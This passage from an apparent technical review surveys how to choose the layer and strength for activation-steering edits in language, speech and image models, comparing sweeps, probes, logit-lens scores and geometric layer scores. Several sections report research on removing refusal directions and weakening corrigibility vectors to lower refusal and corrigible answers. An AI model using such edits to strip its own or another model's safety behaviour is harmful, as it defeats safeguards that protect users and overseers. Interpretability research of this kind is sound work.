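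Even at a good layer, edits barely changed some behaviours. At layer 13 of the 13B model, subtracting the corrigibility vector lowered the average probability of a corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.45, and adding it raised the probability to 0.83. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability, to 0.60.

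In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the sweep for refusal and added the 70B model. The effect peaked at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three model sizes. Edits towards and away from refusal peaked two layers apart in the 7B model, one layer apart in the 13B model and at the same layer in the 70B model. Edits away from refusal had a larger effect than edits towards it. The researchers suggest that safety training had already pushed the models towards refusal, leaving less room to increase it.

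Ali and colleagues also found that the peak effect shrank as the models grew, and fitted the curve y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x), where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for 7B, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to three models, so a close fit is no evidence for its shape. They suspect that the additional computation in larger models weakens the edit's effect. But they left testing stronger vectors to future work, so the larger models may just have needed a larger edit.

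Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a stricter selection procedure. They built candidate refusal directions at every layer and at several token positions in 13 chat models, and compared them on validation prompts that they kept apart from the final tests. The winner was the direction whose removal from the whole network reduced refusal most, provided that it met three conditions:

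- Adding the direction at its own layer had to make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it could change the predictions on harmless prompts only slightly, with a KL divergence below 0.1.
- The direction had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

The depth limit excluded directions that might work only by blocking the opening words of a refusal, such as "I". The chosen layers ranged in relative depth from 0.26 in Llama 2 70B to 0.78 in Qwen 72B. The limit may have affected the choice for Qwen 72B, which was layer 62, because no layer above 63 was allowed.

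For Llama 2, these results can be compared with the two earlier sweeps:

| Model | Panickssery and colleagues, seven behaviours | Ali and colleagues, refusal | Arditi and colleagues, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 32 layers | 13 | About 13 | 14 |
| 13B, 40 layers | Usually 14 or 15 | About 16 | 26 |
| 70B, 80 layers | Not tested | About 32 | 21 |

The teams may disagree about the larger models because they chose layers by different criteria. Arditi and colleagues ranked directions mainly by the effect of removing them at all layers, so the layer they report is the one their best direction was taken from. The other two teams looked for the layer where adding a vector works best.

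Different refusal directions in the same model can also take effect at different layers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares two in Gemma-2-9B-IT: a content direction, which produces warnings about dangerous content, and a deflection direction, which produces more general deflections. Removing the deflection direction had a measurable effect from layer 9, which stayed roughly constant up to layer 31. Removing the content direction had no measurable effect before layer 20. At layer 31, removing it also changed the wording of refusals from statements such as "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings about the request, a change that counting refusals would not detect.

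### Strength and depth in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested far more concepts but only two layers per model. Their benchmark has 500 concepts for each of layers 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they tried 14 edit strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using five of them, and scored it on the other five. The score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

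| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Probe direction | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, with no edit | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Mean-difference edits scored 40% lower at the later layer than at the earlier one in the 2B model, and about 50% lower in the 9B model. Each layer had its own list of concepts, so the later lists might have been harder. This is unlikely, because prompting, which does not involve a layer, did about equally well on both lists for each model.

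The probe direction scored about 0.1 at all four sites. Someone who tested only this direction would have concluded that the layer hardly matters, when the edit barely worked anywhere. Vectors from sparse autoencoders also scored low, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later brought them close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning, by using supervision to select and label the features. A low score at a layer can therefore result from a poorly chosen vector.

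Wu and colleagues also found that as they raised the strength, concept expression rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but rose roughly steadily across the tested range at the later layers. Relevance to the instruction fell at every layer.

The best layer in a sweep at a single strength can therefore be either one, depending on the strength. Suppose that three increasing strengths give concept scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 at an early layer, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at a late one. The early layer scores higher at the first two strengths and lower at the third. One plausible reason is that a strong early edit disrupts the many layers that would otherwise turn it into coherent text about the concept, while a strong late edit can keep raising the probability of related words directly. The theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that the concept score might still fall at later layers if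 the strength went beyond the tested range.

### Concepts with wide and narrow peaks

Robertson and colleagues argue that many apparent failures of steering come from testing the wrong layer or strength. They studied 20 concepts in three models, making each vector by averaging differences over five pairs of prompts and 100 questions. For some concepts, many nearby combinations of layer and strength worked well, but for others a small change in either made the result much worse.

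A sparse sweep can easily miss a narrow peak. If an edit works at only three adjacent layers, testing every fifth layer will miss all three in two cases out of five. But a full sweep takes a lot of compute. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so testing nine strengths at each layer means 720 settings. Robertson and colleagues needed about five minutes on two GPUs to generate 100 answers for one setting, so all 720 would take about 60 hours for a single concept.

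Bayesian optimisation is an alternative to a full sweep that uses earlier results to choose each new setting. After about 15 trials on average, it outperformed a grid that tested every fifth layer at three strengths. It is good for finding a setting that works, but it gives less information than a full sweep about the shape of the peak because it concentrates on promising layers and tests the others only lightly.

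The best layers they found varied considerably between concepts:

| Model | Range of best layers | Where most of them fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2–25 | 15 of 20 concepts at layers 14–19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28–49 | 16 of 20 concepts at layers 28–34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5–45 | 19 of 20 concepts at layers 24–45 |

A middle layer was thus a reasonable default, with clear exceptions. In Gemma 2 2B, the best layers for hedging, Google, the Golden Gate Bridge, and charts and graphs were 24 or 25, near the output. A model can express all four by inserting particular words, which late edits do well, but this does not explain why the best layers for these concepts were nearer the middle in the larger models.

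Both of the very early peaks in the table are for "professional", meaning a formal, businesslike tone. The best layer was 2 in Gemma 2 2B and 5 in Llama 3.3 70B, but 49 in Gemma 3 27B, and all three edits scored about 93 out of 100. Chat models already tend to write this way, so the early edits may have scored well because they barely changed the model's usual style. A sweep therefore needs the unedited model's score for comparison.

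To explain why some concepts are harder to steer, Robertson and colleagues define a concept's *granularity* as the average cosine similarity between difference vectors from the same question, divided by the average over all pairs of difference vectors. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.5, the granularity is 1.2. A high value means that the concept's direction changes from question to question, so one average vector suits none of them especially well. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials to reach 95% of their best score (a correlation of 0.44) and to have lower best scores (−0.46). Granularity is only a rough guide, since each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Still, the results suggest that an edit can work well at only a few layers because its vector averages differing directions, and that a different vector might work at more layers.

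### Choosing a layer for each input

A sweep is normally used to choose the layer with the best average result over many inputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) show in *Where to Steer* that this average can hide large differences between inputs. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 13 datasets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions each, covering behaviours such as narcissism and corrigibility.

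Their main measure, steerability, is the slope of a straight line that shows how the model's preference between two answers changes with the strength of the edit. They measure this preference as the log-probability of the answer that shows the behaviour minus that of the answer that does not, and fit the line to its values at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 1.5 means that each additional unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired answer by about 4.5. A negative slope means that increasing the strength lowers those odds.

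The researchers first compared the best fixed layer for each behaviour with the best layer for each individual question. Choosing the layer separately for each question raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. The steerability gains are an upper limit, because finding the best layer for a question required testing every layer with both answers known.

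#### A worked example with four tokens

Gadgil and colleagues also construct a tiny network to prove that the best layer can depend on the input. Its hidden states have only two entries. Layer 1 looks up a state for the input token, and layer 2 replaces negative entries with zero. A final step computes token scores from the result, and a separate function of those scores measures the desired behaviour. With their numbers, the behaviour score simplifies to

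u = 2a − 1 − p(b),

where a and b are the two entries after layer 2. The penalty p(b) rises from 0 to 3 as b goes from 0 to 4 and stays at 3 until b reaches 12. It then falls by 0.75 for each further unit of b, reaching 0 at 16 and −3 at 20.

The mean-difference vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Token 3's state at layer 1 is (0, −8). Adding the layer 1 vector gives (1, −14), which layer 2 turns into (1, 0), for a score of 1. Without that edit, layer 2 produces (0, 0), and adding the layer 2 vector gives (1, 4), which incurs the full penalty and scores −2.

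The result reverses for token 4, which starts at (0, 16). The edit at layer 1 moves it to (1, 10), where the penalty is 3 and the score is −2. The edit at layer 2 moves it to (1, 20), which is beyond the penalised range, so the score is 4.

| Token | No edit | Edit at layer 1 | Edit at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

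A sweep that averages over the tokens would choose layer 2, even though editing there makes tokens 1 and 3 worse. Choosing the better layer for each token would raise the average to 3.5. The example depends on the behaviour score responding non-linearly to the token scores, because with a linear response layer 2 would always be the better choice. The example proves that the best layer can vary, and the experiments on real models show how much it varies.

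#### Predicting the layer from the prompt

In use, nobody can test every layer on a new prompt with the right answer already known. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the prompt:

1. They swept all layers for each training question and labelled the question with its best layer.
2. They turned the prompt into a vector with a separate text-embedding model from OpenAI.
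3. They trained the predictor to choose the labelled layer from that vector, leaving out layers that were never the best for any training question.
4. For a new prompt, they added the steering vector at the predicted layer, at the last token position.

Each dataset was split into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. The predictor was tested with ordinary mean-difference vectors and with Learn to Steer (L2S), which uses a small network to produce a new vector for each input.

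| Model and vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain | Questions steered the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mean difference | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% | 75.4% → 84.6% |
| Llama, L2S | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% | 89.9% → 91.8% |
| Qwen, mean difference | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% | 83.3% → 85.4% |
| Qwen, L2S | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% | 87.5% → 91.8% |

With mean-difference vectors, the predictor achieved about a third of the possible gain in Llama and about a seventh in Qwen. In Llama, changing the vector mattered more than changing the layer, since L2S at a fixed layer beat mean-difference vectors at predicted layers by a wide margin.

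The advantage persisted when Gadgil and colleagues added text to the prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour, although the predictor had not been trained on such prompts. Average steerability was between 11% and 47% higher than with the fixed layer, depending on the model, vector and added text. The predictor also improved average steerability in Qwen3-32B, a newer model with 64 layers.

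Results on longer answers were more mixed. The researchers compared the total log-probabilities of a good and a bad written answer to each question in two datasets, one about truthfulness and one about safety. For safety in Llama, mean-difference edits had an average slope of −0.045 at the fixed layer and 0.857 at the predicted layers. For truthfulness in Qwen, L2S did slightly worse with predicted layers than with the fixed layer (2.575 against 2.722), though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

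Average steerability can rise a lot while the share of questions steered the right way rises only slightly. For truthfulness in Llama with L2S, the predicted layers raised average steerability from 0.886 to 3.175, but the share of questions steered the right way rose only from 69.1% to 71.1%. The edits mostly moved the log-probabilities further and fixed few of the questions on which steering had failed. GPT-5.5 rated the fluency, repetition and coherence of the generated text about the same with and without steering, with all averages above 4.5 out of 5.

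The predictor chose the labelled best layer in only about 40–45% of cases on these two datasets. A wrong choice could still help, because the second- or third-best layer for an input may beat the fixed one. Once trained, the predictor adds less than a second per prompt, but training it requires a full layer sweep on the training questions. The labels also depend on the size rule, which multiplies every layer's vector by the same strengths and so favors layers with longer vectors. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea from one layer per input to a set of layers.

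### Probe-guided sweeps in image classifiers

The same procedure works outside language, though the size of a probe-guided edit needs particular care. Laguna and colleagues define their intervenability measure for a single slice of a network, so calculating it for every slice would give a layer sweep.

A layer sweep of the chest X-ray classifiers could help show whether the edits failed before fine-tuning because they were made at too late a layer or because the networks did not rely on the findings. This test works only if the probes are accurate enough to guide the edits. Probes at early layers may not be, because the network may not yet have computed the findings in a form that a simple probe can read.

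Edits can differ in size across layers even when the probe is given the same target at every layer. For a linear probe, the length of the edit is the gap between the target and the current reading, divided by the length of the weight vector. If the gap is 1, a weight vector of length 0.5 requires an edit of length 2, while one of length 0.1 requires an edit of length 10. Editing one layer could therefore affect the output more than editing another simply because the edit was larger.

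Laguna and colleagues' practical method balances the probe's error against the distance from the original state, which complicates comparisons between layers. If the hidden states at one layer are ten times as long as at another, the same relative change incurs ten times the distance penalty. With the same balance setting λ, the edit at that layer may therefore stop well short of the target. An experimenter should adjust λ at each layer until the edited states match the target equally well, and report the relative size of the edits with the results.

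Edits to late layers can have effects as narrow in image classifiers as in language models. If the output layer is linear, an edit to the last hidden layer along a "striped" direction adds the same amount to the score for "zebra" whether the image shows a horse or a fish.

### What a peak leaves unexplained

The best layer in a sweep depends on the concept, direction, edit size, inputs and measure of success. It can also depend on the grader. Robertson and colleagues had three language models grade the same steered answers from Gemma 3 27B, produced with 39 combinations of layer and strength for each concept. The same combination scored highest with all three graders for only 9 of the 20 concepts, and for 4 concepts each grader gave its highest score to a different one. The graders' highest scores were similar even when the combinations differed, which suggests that several combinations were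 almost equally good. Reporting the range of layers that score close to the best is therefore more informative than reporting a single layer.

A full sweep may also find no useful layer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of vector that summarise a task from worked examples, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. The researchers searched all layers in up to 36 models and found that results varied widely across model families and sizes. If a method works at the best layer of one model, changing the layer may not be enough to make it work in another.

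When a layer shows no effect, the sweep alone does not reveal why. Panickssery and colleagues provide one reason to suspect the direction itself. In Llama 2 7B, hidden states for refusing and complying answers separated clearly in a two-dimensional projection at layer 10, but not at layer 9. A mean difference taken before that point may capture little of the behaviour, in which case the edit would fail even if later layers preserved it perfectly. Different explanations call for different follow-up measurements:

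| Possible reason for no effect | Follow-up measurement |
|---|---|
| The direction does not represent the concept | Try another direction at the same layer, including one taken from a layer where the edit works |
| The edit is too weak or too strong | Test a wider range of strengths and check fluency |
| Later layers cancel the vector | Measure how much of the vector remains at each later layer |
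| Later layers recover the original concept from other tokens | Edit more token positions, or block attention to the unedited ones |
| Later layers preserve the vector but do not use it | Check whether their outputs change while the vector remains |

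## Predicting the edit layer from unedited activations

Layer sweeps take a lot of compute, so many researchers instead train a concept probe at each layer and edit the layer where the probe is most accurate. Bigelow and colleagues chose layer 9 for their story edits in roughly this way.

Unedited activations may indicate which layer to edit, because a direction can represent a concept only if the hidden states at that layer differ according to the concept. If a layer does not yet encode that a passage is joyful, the average difference between its hidden states for joyful and neutral passages will mostly reflect their vocabulary, and adding that difference may not make the output any more joyful. Probing unedited activations also takes much less computation than testing edits at every layer. One run of the model on an input provides the hidden states of every layer, so Wang and colleagues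 needed only 375 inputs to probe all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, while their sweep of the same layers took 16,800 generated texts.

However, the argument only rules out layers where the concept is unreadable. It doesn't show that the layer where the concept is *most* readable is the best one to edit. Information tends to persist in the residual stream, so a probe can keep improving after the layers that use the concept have run. In the toy network where only layers 18 to 22 used the concept, an edit at layer 24 would do nothing, even if a probe there were perfect.

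### Where probes and edits peak in three models

Wang and colleagues tested the heuristic in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and two other models that take in text, sound and images. They collected 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 images for each of five emotions, averaged each input's hidden states over its tokens, and trained a linear probe at every layer. For Qwen, the probe score measured how well a probe trained on recordings or images classified the emotion of a text. They compared the probe scores with the results of a full layer sweep.

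The table gives the best layer for each purpose, with its relative depth in brackets (the last layer is 1.00). The last column shows the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the effect of the edit.

| Model | Layers | Best for the probe | Best for editing | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
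| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

Layer 20 is Qwen's best layer for joy, anger and sadness combined. Joy alone peaked at layer 18.

Wang and colleagues had preregistered a requirement that either the correlation be below 0.30 or the two peaks be at least five layers apart. All three models met only the distance criterion. Their correlations were 0.30 or higher, so layers with better probes did tend to be better places to edit, even though the single best probe layer was a poor choice.

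The location of a peak can also mislead when the curve is nearly flat at the top. In Qwen, layer 20 was the first layer where the probe reached 95% of its maximum accuracy, and it was also the best layer for editing. This is hindsight from one model, but it suggests that part of the problem is relying on the exact location of the peak. Each transfer score for Qwen also rests on only 125 texts, so an accuracy near 0.56 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and small differences between late layers may be noise.

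Also, most users of the heuristic don't measure transfer accuracy. Someone who wants to edit the mood of generated text would normally train the probe on text, and that probe's accuracy might peak at a different layer.

#### The 26-fold gap

The paper's headline figure is that editing at the probe's best layer was about 26 times weaker than editing in the middle of the network. It comes from a separate experiment with 30 prompts and the same 12% edit size as in the sweep:

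| Edited layers | Change in joy score | 95% interval | Change with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 is the effect of editing four layers (0.549) divided by the effect of editing layer 27 alone (0.021). The estimated effect at layer 18 alone is about seven times that at layer 27. Neither ratio is stable, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero. If the true effect there were at the top of its interval, the four-layer edit would be only about four times as strong. The interval for layer 18 also just includes zero.

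The full sweep is better evidence because it used 100 texts for each emotion, strength and layer, and it also found almost no effect at layer 27. It supports the claim that the layer where the probe works best is a bad place to edit joy in Qwen, but it doesn't support a specific figure for how bad.

#### A shared band and a formula

Wang and colleagues also argue that the best layer for editing stays in a narrow band, at relative depths between 0.48 and 0.74, whatever the architecture. If so, editors could choose a default layer without a probe. But the band covers about a quarter of the network, and three layers picked at random would all fall within a band that wide about one time in six.

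MiniCPM adds little support for predicting the edit layer from unedited activations. When Wang and colleagues edited it at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together, the joy score rose by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, even though layer 18 is next to the model's supposed best layer, 19. In Phi-4, an edit at four layers raised the joy score by 0.415. MiniCPM's editing curve may be close to flat, with a peak at layer 19 by chance.

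To explain where edits work, the paper proposes that the effect of an edit at layer l is proportional to

max(0, probe(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ),

where probe(l) is the probe's accuracy, L is the number of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. The first factor requires the concept to be readable and the second requires enough remaining layers to act on the edit. Suppose that θ is 0.50, τ is 0 and the last layer is 27. If the probe scores 0.58 at layer 20 and 0.60 at layer 27, the formula gives 0.08 × 7 = 0.56 for layer 20 and 0.10 × 0 = 0 for layer 27. A slightly worse reading with seven layers left beats a slightly better reading with none.

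Wang and colleagues fitted θ and τ separately for each model, so a correct answer shows that the formula can fit the editing peak, not that it can predict it. The fit was exact for Qwen and off by one layer for Phi-4. For MiniCPM the formula gave layer 10, nine layers before the measured peak at layer 19. The fitted values also varied a lot, with the formula requiring more than 14 remaining layers in Phi-4 but no minimum in the other two models. Wang and colleagues suggest that in some models edits don't work before a certain depth, even if the concept is readable there. A noisy editing peak in MiniCPM would be a simpler explanation.

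They also applied the logit lens to Qwen. Through layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary, and at layer 23 it jumped to first or second. They conclude that edits work best at layers where the emotion is settled but the model has not yet selected a word.

### Speech recognisers and tool choices

The heuristic also has mixed results in speech recognisers. Bourrel and colleagues ranked each encoder's layers by probe accuracy and by the largest reduction in word errors from an edit at that layer. For speaker sex in Whisper, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.004 when the edits used mean-difference directions and −0.29 when they used probe directions. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, but the mean-difference edit reduced word errors most at layer 23.

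For speaker age in HuBERT, another recogniser, the correlation was 0.64. The probe worked best at layer 13 and the edit at layer 12. On a second collection of recordings, the correlation for age was 0.51 with probe directions. The heuristic would therefore have worked well for age in HuBERT but failed for sex in Whisper.

Every error reduction that the team confirmed in a rerun was below 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, noise could change the ranking of layers and hide a real relationship in Whisper. The positive correlations are also less secure than their p-values of 0.001 and 0.011 suggest, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and 25 layers therefore provide far fewer than 25 independent comparisons.

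Li and Li (2026) found a sharper contrast in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, which studies how a language model decides whether to call a tool such as a flight search, ask the user for missing details, answer directly or decline. They edited hidden states to correct wrong decisions and measured the net gain, which is the number of wrong decisions corrected minus the number of right decisions broken. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes for these errors were about equally good at all layers from 16 to 22, with an AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) of about 0.96. Yet the net gain on validation questions was +13 for edits at layer 16 and +46 at layer 20.

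Edit size is a serious confounder in this apparently strong evidence that probe accuracy is uninformative. Over the same range of layers, the length of the steering vectors grew nearly sevenfold, from 2.12 to 14.26. Li and Li have no verified record of the dose they used for this model, so the edits at layer 20 may have been much larger. They attribute the weak result at layer 16 to a direction poorly aligned with the main axis of variation there, and they describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

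Li and Li did fix the absolute length in their later experiments. In three other models, they used a probe on the hidden state at one layer to decide whether an edit was needed, and made the edit five or six layers earlier. As a control, they applied the same vector, at the same length, at the probe's layer. They scored each edit by its target gain, which is the number of errors it corrected minus the number it changed to a different wrong decision, as a share of all errors of that type.

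| Model | Edit at the earlier layer | Edit at the probe's layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.276 (layer 21) | 0.058 (layer 26) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.081 (layer 21) | −0.024 (layer 26) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.073 (layer 24) | −0.010 (layer 30) |

These vectors clearly worked worse at the probe's layer than at the earlier one. But unlike Wang and colleagues, Li and Li did not build a new direction for the later layer or rescale the vector to the hidden states there, so the comparison may favour the earlier layer.

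### Reading the concept with the model's own output matrix

Trained probes find some way to separate two groups too easily. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on the 2,304-dimensional hidden states of Gemma-2-2B for five kinds of task, and they were more than 93% accurate at every layer. When accuracy is that high everywhere, ranking layers by it is little help in choosing where to edit.

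Billa's alternative is the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main component is a logit-lens score, the share of prompts for which the logit lens at a given layer ranks the correct answer first, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of". The score requires no training, so a separator that the model never uses cannot inflate it. The score takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try an edit at each layer of a 32-layer model.

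This score might predict an edit's effect because, at a layer where the output matrix can already decode the answer, the mean difference in activations between prompts with that answer and prompts without it should point towards the answer's token. The score therefore forecasts the edit's direct effect, but it contains no information about what later layers will compute from the edit.

To test the score, Billa picked one answer for each kind of task, such as "November" for sequences, and built a mean-difference vector towards it at every layer. The table shows how much the edit raised that answer's probability at the layer each method selected.

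| Task | Best layer in a full sweep | Highest logit-lens score | Second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Changing a word's form or meaning | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | Not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | Not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

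Choosing the layer by logit-lens score nearly matched the sweep, while the trained probe failed badly on sequences. But always editing the second-to-last layer did almost as well as the logit-lens score, with 97% of the sweep's total across the five tasks. Billa excluded the final layer from the choice because the logit lens behaves oddly there. This mattered a great deal for geography, where the score was highest at the final layer but the edit there achieved only 0.1% of the best effect.

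In these tasks, choosing a layer by the score mostly amounts to choosing a late one. Across the 26 layers, the score's rank correlation with the edit's effect was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the task. But both the score and the effect rise with depth, and controlling for layer number reduced the correlation over all tasks to 0.51. Billa also added the mean differences without normalizing their lengths, so late layers may have received larger edits.

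The same experiments included a tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer before the output matrix. It detects answers earlier, but the layers selected with it were worse for four of the five tasks. That makes sense if the direct effect dominates, because an edit reaches the output matrix without that correction.

#### Which concepts can be edited at all

The score seems more useful for predicting whether an edit can work at some layer. Billa built 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and compared each concept's highest logit-lens score with the largest effect of any edit. The correlation was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, it was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama-8B.

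Parity was an exception. The logit lens decoded "even" or "odd" on about a quarter of prompts, but the edit barely changed the answer. When Billa passed the edit vector through the output matrix, "odd" ranked below the top 13,000 tokens, so the direction that separated the two groups of prompts was almost unrelated to the word the edit was supposed to produce.

Billa also trained a small network to adjust each hidden state before it reached the output matrix. For sequences, this network recovered most answers from layer 1 onwards, while the plain logit lens found hardly any before layer 19. Billa concludes that a concept can be present in a form that mean-difference edits cannot use. This may be true for these tasks but does not hold in general, because the model's own later layers also convert information into a form that the output matrix can decode. If they convert an early edit too, the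 edit can work even if it is not initially aligned with the output.

#### Why the logit lens would have failed for joy

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, edits to the joy concept worked best five layers before the emotion word reached the top of the logit lens's ranking, and did almost nothing in the last three layers. Choosing the layer with the highest logit-lens score would have meant editing the wrong part of the network.

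The two papers measured different outcomes, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Billa mainly measured the probability of a particular next token, which a late edit can raise directly. Wang and colleagues scored the mood of texts up to 80 tokens long, which depends on many words that each have to fit their context. A logit-lens score is a sensible guide to the edit layer when the goal is a specific answer, but a poor one when the concept needs further processing in later layers to be expressed.

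Some kinds of late edit can still change a whole phrase. Billa built a vector from prompts about London and Paris and added it at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. The model then continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of edit at layer 13, the middle of the network, left the text unchanged.

Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa instead used a measure much closer to a probe, which was how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless requests at each layer. In a 16-layer Llama model, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the edit's effect across the eight layers tested. Readability therefore predicted the edit's effect very well in this case, though both again rose with depth.

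### Scores based on the geometry of the examples

Other methods score a layer using the same paired examples that researchers use to build a mean-difference direction. Unlike a sweep or causal tracing, these methods involve no intervention. They differ in which feature of the examples they measure.

#### Opposite signs

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) compute the difference between the two classes' mean activations at every layer and keep the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. They then project each class's mean activation at each layer onto this direction and edit every layer where the two projections have opposite signs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both projections were near zero in the early layers, had opposite signs in the middle layers, and moved closer together again towards the end.

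The rule suits the edit that Dang and Ngo use, which rotates the hidden state towards the concept without changing its length. If the two classes point in opposite directions, a rotation can move a state from one class to the other. For an edit that adds a vector, it does not particularly matter whether the class averages fall on opposite sides of zero. Averages of 1 and 5, which are four units apart, would fail the rule, but averages of −0.5 and 0.5, which are only one unit apart, would pass.

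Dang and Ngo compared their method, Selective Steering, with adding vectors, deleting the concept's direction, and earlier rotation methods that edit all layers. Its clearest benefit was preserving the model's other abilities. In Qwen2.5-3B, one earlier rotation method reduced the score on a set of maths problems from 0.88 to zero, while Selective Steering left it at 0.88. But the earlier method also used a different rotation formula, which changes the length of the hidden state, so we can't tell from this result how much the layer rule contributed.

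In a separate experiment, Dang and Ngo kept the new formula and compared their rule with editing a random half of the layers, the first half, the second half, or all of them. This isolates the choice of layers, but it gives their rule an advantage because they used the rotation angle that worked best with it, when they should have found the best angle for each alternative.

#### LayerNavigator

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add two scores together. *Discriminability* is the share of the variation along the edit direction that lies between the two classes:

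D = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between the class averages and W is the variance within the classes. *Consistency*, C, is the average cosine similarity between the difference vector of each pair and the mean of all the difference vectors. Suppose that the class averages are 4 units apart and the variance within each class is 1. With equally large classes, B is (4/2)² = 4, so D is 4/5 = 0.8. If C is 0.6, the layer scores 1.4.

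D and C are each plausibly linked to how well an edit works. When D is low, the two classes overlap, and the edit is small compared with the ordinary variation between inputs. When C is low, the concept's direction varies between pairs, so the average direction fits few of them. Robertson and colleagues' results on granularity support the link with C, since concepts whose directions varied more between questions were harder to steer.

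Sun and colleagues designed the score mainly for choosing several layers at once, where a sweep would have to try an enormous number of combinations. They report better alignment with the target behaviour than with existing selection strategies, for negligible extra computation.

#### TopoSteer

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that LayerNavigator overlooks how widely the difference vectors spread. Their score for a layer works as follows:

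1. Standardise every coordinate of the hidden states, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate.
2. Subtract the two states in each pair and treat the resulting difference vector as a point.
3. Join all the points with the shortest possible set of straight lines between them, which mathematicians call a minimum spanning tree.
4. Add up the lengths of the lines. The layer with the largest total ranks first.

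In one dimension, differences of 2, 3 and 6 give a tree of length 1 + 3 = 4. Differences of 12, 13 and 16 also give a tree of length 4, although their average is much larger. So the average difference, which is the vector that the edit adds, affects the score only indirectly, through the standardisation.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their score and LayerNavigator's discriminability can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose that, in the layer with B = 4 and W = 1, every example's deviation from its class average doubles while the averages stay the same. W rises to 4 and D falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but the spanning tree doubles in length if the standardisation is held fixed.

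The proof shows that the two scores disagree but not which one is right. It is puzzling that more spread should be a good sign, because widely scattered differences seem harder to represent with one average vector. Robertson and colleagues' findings suggest the same. The case for TopoSteer therefore rests on its experimental results.

#### How the scores compare with a random layer

Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on six personality traits in five models. They used about 700 pairs to build each vector and score the layers. They then measured the average probability of the answer that matches the trait on 100 other questions. The table gives this probability, in percent, with each rule selecting a single layer. The unit-length version of TopoSteer first scales every difference vector to length one, so that only directions matter.

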